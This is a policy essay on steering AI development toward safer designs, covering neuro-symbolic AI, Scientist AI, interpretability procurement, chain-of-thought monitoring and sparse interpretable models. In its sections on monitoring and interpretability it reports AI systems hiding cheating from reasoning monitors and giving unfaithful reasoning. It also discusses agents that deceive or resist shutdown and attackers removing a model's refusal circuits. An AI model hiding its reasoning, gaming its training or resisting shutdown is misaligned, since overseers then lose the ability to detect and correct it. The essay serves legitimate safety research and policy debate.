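The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He thought that stopping a technology with large commercial potential was probably impossible, but that governments could still influence how fast different technologies developed, and perhaps which came first. He argued that they should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, for example, they should promote vaccines and diagnostic tests and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

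Suppose a new kind of cyberattack will become possible in eight years, and a defence against it in ten. More money for computer science in general might bring both forward by three years, but the defence would still come two years after the attack. If the government funds only the defence, the defence arrives in year seven, a year before the attack.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) recommends advancing safety, defensive and substitute technologies. A safety technology makes a risky technology less dangerous, a defensive one protects people from it, and a substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. In AI, a tool for finding hidden faults in LLMs would be a safety technology, and a more controllable design that replaced LLMs would be a substitute. The paper's main precedent is low-emission energy. The approach works only if someone can foresee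 a technology's effects and alter its timing, and Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues found both "sometimes viable". The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), keeps that cautious conclusion.

The mathematician John von Neumann doubted in 1955 that anyone could separate harmful technology from the rest, because the underlying sciences are too intertwined. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his remark that attempts to keep military science apart from open science succeed for perhaps five years. This is a serious objection to suppressing a technology permanently. It matters less if the goal is only to develop a defence first, since five years is a long time in AI.

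A more awkward problem is that well-informed people disagree about which technologies are safer. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looks purely defensive but which many analysts thought would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's own 2002 list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence, and that it could help with other threats. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put superintelligence on such a list.

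Nielsen accepts that it is often clear whether an existing technology, such as flame-retardant building materials, improves safety, and recommends that independent groups keep reassessing technologies whose effects are less certain. Interpretability research is one example, because it may help developers find dangerous behaviour but may also help them make a model more capable.

### Learning combined with written rules

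*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a report for the US foreign policy think tank New Lines Institute, proposes that the US government invest about $1.5 billion in neuro-symbolic AI over five years. The money would go to safety-critical uses, where a failure could injure people or damage the environment. Carchidi argues that today's models are too inaccurate and inconsistent for such uses, and that higher benchmark scores have not brought guarantees about how the models will behave.

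Spending would start at $200 million and rise each year. At a steady rate, the increase would have to be about 20 per cent a year, bringing the fifth year's spending to a little over $400 million. Carchidi also wants the National Science Foundation to set up a neuro-symbolic research institute with $80 million to $100 million over five years, about four or five times the usual amount. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would bring researchers together to develop new tests. The researchers would have to avoid relying too heavily on methods that learn from data, but they would not have to call their work neuro-symbolic.

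One objection is that engineers could simply isolate the part of a system that makes mistakes. Carchidi replies that the other parts still need its output. Suppose a system has ten parts, each of which works 99.9 per cent of the time, and any failure stops the whole system. If the failures are independent, the system works

0.999^10 ≈ 99 per cent of the time,

which is far below the 99.999 per cent that Carchidi mentions as a standard for critical systems. And if engineers isolate the learned part so completely that its errors don't matter, they lose most of the benefit of including it.

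Another objection is that the government would shift money from a proven method to an unproven one. Carchidi answers that companies will keep paying for machine learning whatever the government does, and that neural networks were also a long shot when the National Science Foundation supported the physicist John Hopfield in the 1980s. This is a good argument for funding research but a weak reason to expect it to succeed, since expert systems also received public money in the 1980s and fell short of expectations.

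Carchidi's earlier paper, the New Lines Institute's *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined by Machine Learning*, went further and presented neuro-symbolic AI as the best candidate for the field's next dominant paradigm. The case for using it in safety-critical systems is easier to defend. LLMs have become much more capable since March 2026, so another paradigm is less likely to replace them soon, but a more capable model can still lack the guarantees that an aircraft or a power station needs.

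### An AI without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals of its own. He founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop this "Scientist AI". Most AI companies are instead building agents, which plan and act to achieve a goal. Bengio worries that a capable agent may deceive people or resist being switched off if that helps it reach its goal.

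Scientist AI would propose explanations for what it observes and estimate how likely each one is. One use would be to check other companies' agents. For example, an agent that manages a hospital's computers might propose deleting old files. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that this would destroy patient records. If the estimate exceeded a limit the hospital had set, such as 1 in 10,000, the software would block the deletion.

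The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* adds that the system will have no memory. In July 2026 LawZero published a mathematical argument for the design's safety, which it announced in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The argument applies only to a system that satisfies its assumptions, which engineers still have to build. People could also turn a good predictor into something close to an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and carrying out the answer.

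Private donors paid for LawZero's early work. It had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*), and the chipmaker Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026. In September, LawZero (2026) announced a much larger commitment from the governments of Canada and Germany, of up to C$300 million.

Canada and Germany also have industrial aims. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) reports that LawZero will open an office in Berlin and work with two Canadian data centre companies to set up its computers in Canada. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke of building the next generation of AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms". A government with both aims could consider the programme a success if it created jobs and data centres, even if no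 company ever used Scientist AI.

### Buying AI that people can understand

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, asks the US government to favour a property of AI systems, interpretability, rather than a particular design. The government would make interpretability a research priority and fund it with grants, prizes and tax credits. Federal agencies would work with AI companies and interpretability researchers to find and fix weaknesses in systems for national security. When agencies buy advanced AI for high-stakes work, they would prefer systems whose inner workings people understand better.

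The memo's argument depends on timing. It cites a company estimate that researchers may need five to ten years to reliably understand how models work internally, while some experts expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. The memo argues that without faster progress in understanding models, the government would have to choose between using powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind countries that use them.

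To build the preference into purchasing, an agency could add the risk of hidden faults to each system's price. Suppose one supplier asks $10 million for an opaque system and another asks $11 million for a more interpretable one. If officials put the expected cost of hidden faults at $3 million and $1 million, the totals are

opaque system: 10 + 3 = $13 million

interpretable system: 11 + 1 = $12 million

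and the agency buys the interpretable one. If they put the first figure at $1.5 million, the opaque system wins. The method therefore needs a reliable way to rank systems, and the Federation of American Scientists concedes that this is currently hard to define. It suggests that the government's standards agency could start developing measures, but also that this may be premature.

The order of these steps matters because a purchasing preference without a good measure would reward whichever supplier wrote the most convincing description of its product. Research on measurement could be useful even if agencies never changed how they buy AI.

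### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many of today's LLMs write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes argue that developers should try to keep this text readable. On a long or difficult task, a model may have to use the text as working memory, so a person or another AI system reading it may notice a plan to cheat or cause harm.

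Developers could easily lose this advantage. More training that rewards only correct answers may lead models to write in ways people can't follow, and a new architecture might reason in internal numbers with no text. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can use the reasoning, publish the results and take them into account when they train and release models. These requests are mainly to companies, but a government could turn them into a reporting requirement, and it would then be favouring designs that reason in text.

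Readable reasoning can still be a poor account of how a model reached its answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the company's models, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Carchidi cites work by Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and colleagues, who trained models on mazes with worked solutions. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes found correct routes about as well as those trained on the matching steps.

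Carchidi concludes that people cannot rely on a model's written reasoning in safety-critical systems. But incomplete reasoning can still be useful for monitoring if it reveals misconduct often enough. Evidence up to 2026 suggests that it often does, especially when a model has to reason at length. Written reasoning is better evidence when it reveals a problem than when it appears harmless.

A strict rule could make a model's written reasoning less informative. When OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A government that required harmless-looking reasoning might get the same result, much as Volkswagen responded to emissions tests by building cars that fully controlled their emissions only during testing. It would be safer to require companies to report how well monitoring works and to forbid them from training the reasoning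 to look good.

### Public computers for chosen research

Governments can also offer computing power to research they prefer. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that officials can count and withhold AI chips because they are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Many public schemes already give machine time to universities and non-profits that can't afford it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could reserve some of that time for technologies that reduce risk, such as cyberdefence, or for making AI safer. A more ambitious version is an international laboratory for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, in which countries would share the cost of a large computing cluster.

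The UK-led Alignment Project already funds AI research on a small scale without prescribing a design. It selects projects by their aim, which is to keep advanced AI transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight. It offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million and dedicated computing power, according to the Government of Canada (2025), which has joined the project. It also connects them with private investors.

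Sastry and colleagues warn that computers are of little value without people who know how to use them, and that poorly supervised research can be risky. Many economists would also rather give researchers money than computers, and let them decide what to buy. But universities often struggle to get enough chips when they bid against large companies, which is a reason to provide the machines directly.

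Safety research may also speed up AI in general. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this in some scenarios by adding a fifth of the computing power used for safety to the amount used for capability research:

effective capability research = capability compute + 0.2 × safety compute.

Suppose companies devote 90 units of research to capability and 10 to safety, and a fifth of safety research also advances capability. Effective capability research is then 92 units. If a government adds 40 units for safety, effective capability research rises to 100, an increase of about 9 per cent, while safety research grows by 400 per cent. The one-fifth is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher for interpretability methods that help developers improve their models. But even with a fairly large spillover, the policy would still increase safety research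 by a larger percentage than capability research.

### Backing several designs

A government that doubts its ability to choose between AI paradigms can fund several at once. Carchidi relies partly on this argument, describing neuro-symbolic research as a hedge in case machine learning never becomes reliable enough. Carchidi also quotes the researcher Grace Kind, who thinks another architecture is unlikely to replace the transformer but warns that interpretability researchers might have to start again if one did. Tools for studying several kinds of system would give some protection against having to start again.

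If five approaches each have a 10 per cent chance of producing a useful alternative to LLMs, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent.

In practice, the five approaches' chances are not fully independent, since a shortage of chips or good data could hold them all back. Carchidi's $1.5 billion would also give each approach only $300 million over five years, enough for a good deal of research but far less than leading companies spend on LLMs.

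Officials would still have to decide what counts as a separate paradigm, how long each one gets to show results and which results to compare. Short stages like SPRIND's save money but favour ideas that develop quickly, while a programme as cheap as CIFAR's can wait longer for results.

### The closest earlier cases

Each proposal resembles something governments have tried before, though the differences could change the outcome:

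| Proposal | Main instrument | Closest earlier case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Research grants | Japan's Fifth Generation project | It keeps neural networks and aims at particular uses |
| Scientist AI | Public money for one non-profit | The Human Brain Project | One organisation can change course faster than a large consortium |
| Interpretability | Research money and a purchasing preference | The Orange Book | The Orange Book had defined ratings from the start |
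| Readable reasoning | Company reports, perhaps later a rule | US car emission limits | Models already have the property, but nobody has an agreed unit for it |
| Computing power for safety | Reserved machine time | DARPA's MOSIS chip service | MOSIS accepted researchers' own designs and did not favour one purpose |
| Several paradigms | Grants in stages | DARPA's competing parallel computers | Teams would have to agree on more than speed |

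Neuro-symbolic systems can learn part of what they need, whereas ICOT's machines depended on rules that people had to write, so the comparison with the Fifth Generation project is less damaging to neuro-symbolic AI than it looks. But ICOT also found few users, even though it built what it had promised. Carchidi's plan for new tests would help only if hospitals, power companies and other likely buyers had a say in them.

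### Setting the result and leaving the design open

The opposing view is that governments should specify how safe an AI system must be and let developers decide how to achieve it. Officials would then not have to know in advance which design was better. For example, a rule might limit how often a medical system may recommend a dangerous dose. One company could meet it with an LLM and a separate checking program, and another with a neuro-symbolic system.

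Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* (2026) provides much of the argument for this approach, although it is mainly about when and how to regulate AI. They argue that governments have been very bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also warn that rules are hard to change once a government has committed to them, so they recommend light rules for now and heavy spending on the government's ability to understand and regulate AI later.

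Even a rule that doesn't specify a design can become outdated if it uses the wrong measure. A 2024 California bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after reportedly spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update such definitions without a new law.

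Supporters of a particular design can answer that nobody yet knows how to test the results that matter most. Suppose a rule allows one dangerous failure in 100,000 uses. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets it, testers would need about

3 / 0.00001 = 300,000

trials without a single failure, under conditions that match real use. An LLM may face so many different situations that no set of trials represents them all, and each new version might need new trials. A design that engineers can partly inspect or prove correct would depend less on such tests.

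Winter and Bullock reply that governments should start building the ability to test models now, because recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years. They want governments to evaluate models themselves and to support independent evaluators. In the meantime, a government could require companies to manage their risks but let them choose the measures, or write rules that take effect only when a model reaches a stated danger level. Laws in California and New York already require the largest developers to publish safety plans, and the EU's code of practice calls for more detailed reports. Outside auditors could check whether companies follow their plans. But such requirements can turn into paperwork, as the Orange Book's did.

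The lack of good tests also weakens the case for choosing a design. If officials cannot measure how controllable an LLM is, they will struggle to show that a neuro-symbolic system or Scientist AI is more controllable. Carchidi, the Federation of American Scientists, and Winter and Bullock all call for better measurement, which may be the most useful first step.

They differ more over the risks of waiting. While governments develop tests, companies will keep improving LLMs and building products around them, and in Arthur's model each new adopter makes a later change of path harder. A rule that specifies only the required result can't help if no alternative design exists when it takes effect. Winter and Bullock's reasoning allows for funding alternatives, because they worry mainly about burdens on innovation, not public spending. They would accept a policy with a 95 per cent chance of wasting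 its money if it had a 5 per cent chance of improving the outcome of the transition to very powerful AI. Research grants for other designs could meet that standard, as long as no company had to adopt the results.

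## Could a more interpretable AI design compete, and would it be safer?

Companies will voluntarily adopt an interpretable design only if it works well enough at a price they can accept. The designs built so far range from affordable to prohibitively expensive, and the cost seems to rise with how much of the system people can read. Safety is harder to judge, because researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability and have seldom tested whether it prevents harm.

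### Removing most of the connections

A neural network's weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one of its simple units, or neurons, affects another. In an ordinary network, nearly all the weights are in use, and each neuron takes part in many unrelated calculations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

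The team then looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a given task, which researchers call a circuit. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. The circuit works in three steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another registers whether the mark is single or double.
2. At the end of the quoted text, a component that looks back over earlier text finds the opening mark and copies its type.
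3. The model outputs the matching mark.

This circuit needs only nine connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse models' circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall performance.

Gao and colleagues also predicted a mistake by understanding another circuit, which determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The circuit averages a signal from the open brackets over all the text so far. Two open brackets among 10 symbols would give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols only 0.02. The team therefore expected the model to go wrong on long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so a readable design can reveal faults in other designs too.

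However, Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. AI chips are fastest when they multiply full blocks of numbers, and they gain little from the randomly scattered zeros in sparse models. Better methods could reduce the extra computation, but the team thinks sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

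### How many years behind?

A compute penalty can be converted into time. Suppose a design needs g times as much computation as its rivals, and better methods let the whole field do the same work with r times less computation each year. With equal computing budgets, the design is behind by

years behind = ln g / ln r.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the field's efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. A penalty of 100 then means a delay of

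ln 100 / ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years,

and a penalty of 1,000 means about 3.9 years.

To catch up, the design has to improve faster than the field. If its own efficiency grows ninefold a year, the penalty shrinks by a factor of 9 / 6 = 1.5 each year, and the design draws level after

ln 100 / ln 1.5 ≈ 11 years.

The calculation assumes that the design gets as much computing power as the leading models. With a tenth of that, a penalty of 100 would have the same effect as a penalty of 1,000. It also assumes that the penalty stays the same as models grow, although Gao and colleagues measured it only on small ones. Improvements such as better training data would help both designs, but new chips built for ordinary networks would widen the gap.

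The formula also leaves out the cost of using the model. If an ordinary model's answer costs one cent, an equally good answer from a sparse model would cost between $1 and $10. A hospital might pay that for a few important decisions, but a company that answers millions of routine questions would not. On the other hand, a delay of a few years matters little for a task that older models already did well.

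### Cheaper designs that show less

Researchers can also make the neurons readable without constraining the weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a tiny model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to respond at a time. This made the neurons specialise. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

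An ordinary model needed 1,024 neurons per layer to perform equally well, so the readable one was eight times wider. The extra width need not mean eight times the computation, because many large models already use only part of their network at each step. Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required about 2.3 times the width. These results are encouraging, but they come from a five-layer model that writes children's stories, so they are weak evidence of what a readable LLM would cost.

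The start-up Guide Labs built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, with about eight billion adjustable numbers. The model converts its internal signals into concepts before it produces each word. People labelled some of these concepts in advance, and the model learned others during training. Suppose the labelled concepts contribute 6 points to the score for the word "doctor", the unlabelled ones 3, and everything else 1. Concepts then account for 90 per cent of the score, but only 60 per cent comes from concepts whose meanings people chose.

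According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Steerling-8B is competitive with open models of similar size for the computation used to train it. Its penalty therefore looks far smaller than the sparse models'. But a model can be competitive for the computation used to train it and still be well behind the best models of its size, let alone the leading LLMs.

| Design | What people can read | Reported cost | Largest test |
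|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse models (Gao and colleagues) | Individual connections and the circuits they form | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Small models trained on Python code |
| Sparse Transformer (Korznikov and colleagues) | Individual neurons | Layers eight times wider | A five-layer model trained on children's stories |
| Steerling-8B (Guide Labs) | Concepts just before the output | Competitive for the computation used | A general model with about eight billion adjustable numbers |

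These models differ too much for a strict comparison, but they suggest that a low compute penalty may simply mean that people can read less of the system.

### Where simple models already do as well

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes the idea that interpretable models are usually less accurate. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that simple models often match complex ones when the data come in meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous offences. One of her examples is a model that uses three rules to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system that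 American courts use and whose workings are secret.

The argument is strong for data of this kind, and a bank or court should try a simple model first. Such a model works because someone has already reduced a complicated case to a few informative facts. A language model starts with raw text, in which a single word means little without the words around it.

*A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates the difference with WordNet, a database from the 1990s. People entered the relationships between words by hand, so anyone can see why WordNet links "car" with "automobile". An LLM also learns that "jelly" often follows "peanut butter and", and a vast number of other associations that nobody could write down.

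Garcez (2025) argues in *AI beyond ChatGPT* that neuro-symbolic AI could bring the benefits of readable rules to neural networks. Developers would extract rules from a partly trained network, check them with formal logic, build them back into the network and continue training. Garcez expects the result to be safer and fairer and to need less data and energy, which would make the compute penalty smaller than one. But one of the main examples is a network that predicts problem gambling, a much narrower task than those LLMs perform. Garcez also relied partly on signs that LLMs' progress was levelling off, but LLMs have since become far more capable.

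Rudin's evidence shows that many of the decisions governments worry about don't need an LLM, and an agency that prefers interpretable systems could begin with those decisions. The evidence doesn't show that an interpretable LLM would be as good as an opaque one.

### What public money could buy

DARPA's XAI programme cost about $21 million a year, ARIA's Safeguarded AI averages about £17 million, and SPRIND's challenge will average about €60 million. Carchidi's plan for neuro-symbolic AI would average $300 million a year. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest about $200 billion that year, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned $175 billion to $185 billion. Carchidi's yearly budget would be about 0.08% of the two companies' combined planned investment, though not all of that investment was for AI.

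The compute penalty widens this gap. A 100-fold penalty would raise the cost of a training run about the size of DeepSeek's from $6 million to $600 million, and a 1,000-fold penalty would raise it to $6 billion. Carchidi's whole five-year budget would cover two runs at $600 million each, but not one at $6 billion.

Public programmes of this size cannot produce a sparse rival to the leading LLMs, but they can pay for many small experiments. The sparse models tested so far are tiny by industry standards, and a university could train similar ones. The money is probably best spent finding out whether the penalty can fall from 100 to, say, three, at which point some companies might pay the difference themselves. A programme would also have to keep comparing its models with ordinary ones, whose rapid improvement led ARIA to cancel its specialised laboratory.

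### How researchers measure interpretability

To favour the more interpretable design, officials would need to recognise it. Korznikov and colleagues used a common automated test:

1. Researchers pick a neuron and collect the passages of text to which it responds most strongly.
2. Another AI model reads the passages and describes what they have in common.
3. Using only that description, the AI model sorts 20 new passages into those that should activate the neuron and those that should not.
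4. The score is the share of passages it sorts correctly, averaged over many neurons.

Guessing would score 0.5. The readable story model scored 0.866, or about 17 out of 20 passages, while the ordinary model with the same performance scored 0.605, or about 12. The test measures whether people can predict when a neuron is active, but not how that activity affects the model's answer.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights in a way that does measure their effect. They set a weight to zero and noted where the model's predictions changed. An AI model then wrote a description of the affected text, such as words about speaking. The score depends on how much of the lost performance returns when the weight works only in certain places:

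score = the smaller of (share regained where the description applies) and (1 − share regained everywhere else).

If the model regains 80 per cent in the places described and 15 per cent elsewhere, the score is the smaller of 0.80 and 0.85, which is 0.80. The pass mark was 0.75, and the description could not apply to more than half of the text. The share of nonzero weights that passed depended heavily on how strict the test was:

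| Model | Tested on the text used to write the description | Reliable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small general model | 12% | 0.4% |

Both tests favour the sparse models, which is good evidence that sparsity helps. But a regulator who required 30 per cent would approve the Python model only under the easier test. Even in that model, most of the working weights remain unexplained.

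Other researchers use different measures. Gao and colleagues counted the connections in a circuit, but acknowledged that a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) tested models with about 416 million parameters, trained to choose steps in mathematical proofs, at five levels of sparsity.

In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) found no standard way to compare interpretability methods. Researchers often report their best examples and leave out the failures. They propose judging an explanation on five points: whether it reflects the model's real calculation, how much of that calculation it covers, whether repeating the analysis gives the same result, whether changing the parts it names has the expected effect, and whether people can understand it. An explanation could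 do well on one point and badly on another, so officials would still have to decide how much each counts.

### A readable part and a readable whole

When Leo Gao announced OpenAI's work in the forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale. He pointed out that the circuits behind a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than a few neurons. These circuits matter most for safety, and nobody has yet shown that people could read them.

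One obstacle is the amount of work needed to understand a model's circuits. Gao and colleagues spent about a day studying each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. If a capable model contained a million circuits, one researcher would need about 4,000 years at that rate. AI could do much of this work, but people would then have to trust its summaries. Gao and colleagues also accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Eurotra's linguists had a similar problem with their thousands of translation rules.

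A system can also have readable parts that barely influence what it does. The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises this concern about Guide Labs' model, because its developers trained the concepts to match human labels. The model might learn to display the expected concepts while something else determines its answers, much as OpenAI's model learned to hide its cheating. Researchers could check by suppressing a concept and seeing whether the answers change as its label predicts.

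The evidence on larger models is mixed. In OpenAI's experiments, a bigger sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights was both more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that, after further training, Steerling-8B's concepts accounted for more of its output and matched their labels better, but its labelled and unlabelled concepts overlapped more. That overlap could make it harder to tell which kind of concept is responsible for an answer.

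### Ordinary models are getting easier to study

An interpretable design also has to compete with methods for studying ordinary LLMs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates an LLM's mixed signals into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. By mid-2024 researchers could use sparse autoencoders on models with billions of adjustable numbers. In one of Anthropic's models they found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When they strengthened that feature, the model talked about the bridge no matter what people asked.

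Most features are less tidy. ARI describes one that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but often failed to respond to "short". Researchers have since learned to trace how features influence one another as a model produces a particular answer, by replacing parts of the model with a more readable approximation. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits researchers find typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour, and the dangerous part could be in the unexplained remainder.

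The approximation may also reach the same answers in a different way, so the original model could have a circuit for deceiving people even if the approximation has none. Korznikov and colleagues tested tools of this kind on their tiny story model, where they already knew which neurons the tools should find. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real neurons, a sparse autoencoder scored 0.465. A transcoder, which learns how a layer turns its input into its output, scored 0.709.

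An interpretable model can be useful even if nobody deploys it. OpenAI's team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translated between the two. When the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. A government could fund such models as research tools, and the extra compute they need would matter much less than if they were deployed.

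Methods for interpreting networks after training will remain important for some time because companies still deploy ordinary networks. However, researchers developed most current tools specifically for transformers.

### Would people be safer?

Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding an AI system makes it safer "largely untested", though many researchers hold it. To test it, researchers could hide faults in 50 models and give the models to two groups of auditors, only one of which could look inside them. If that group found 40 of the faults and the other found 38 by ordinary testing, looking inside would have added little.

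Interpretability must also make up for any loss of ability. Suppose an opaque system misses two tumours in every 100 scans, and doctors cannot tell when it is wrong. An interpretable system misses five, but its explanations help doctors catch two of those. Three tumours still go undetected, so patients do worse than with the opaque system. They would do better only if doctors caught at least four of the five.

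Such comparisons are a poor guide to rare disasters, which testers may never see. The best safety argument for an interpretable design is that looking inside the system can provide evidence in these cases that testing cannot. But people may trust a partial explanation too much.

### If the alternative succeeds

A successful new design might make dangerous abilities cheaper as well as useful ones. A tenfold saving in computation, on the scale of the improvements SPRIND asked for, would be worth

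ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

of the field's normal efficiency gains, all at once. Companies could copy the efficient part of a published design and leave out the part that makes it interpretable. Interpretability can help attackers too, since someone who can find the part of a model that refuses dangerous requests may be able to remove it.

This risk depends on the compute penalty. A design that needs 100 times as much computation is unlikely to speed up the leading companies, although researchers may learn something from it that improves ordinary models. A design with no penalty poses a greater risk. A public funder could require tests for dangerous abilities before each new stage, and publish the tools for understanding a model before the methods for making it more capable.

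Success would also give companies a reason to influence how "interpretable" is defined. In *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, updated March 2026), Adebayo calls Steerling-8B the first large-scale inherently interpretable language model and says that reverse engineering has not produced systems people can reliably steer. Adebayo is the chief executive of Guide Labs, which would gain if buyers agreed. ARI suggests tax credits or purchasing preferences for models that their developers can show they understand. If these were adopted, Guide Labs would benefit from a test based on labelled concepts, while LLM companies would benefit from one that accepted after-the-fact explanations or readable reasoning.

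Officials could reduce this influence by having independent testers hide faults in each company's model and count how many an outside auditor finds. The testers would keep the faults secret until the audit was over, as DARPA did with its speech recordings, and would change them every year. Companies could use any method to help the auditor, so the test would not favour a particular design. Companies would still have an incentive to prepare for the kinds of fault that testers usually choose, and a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.
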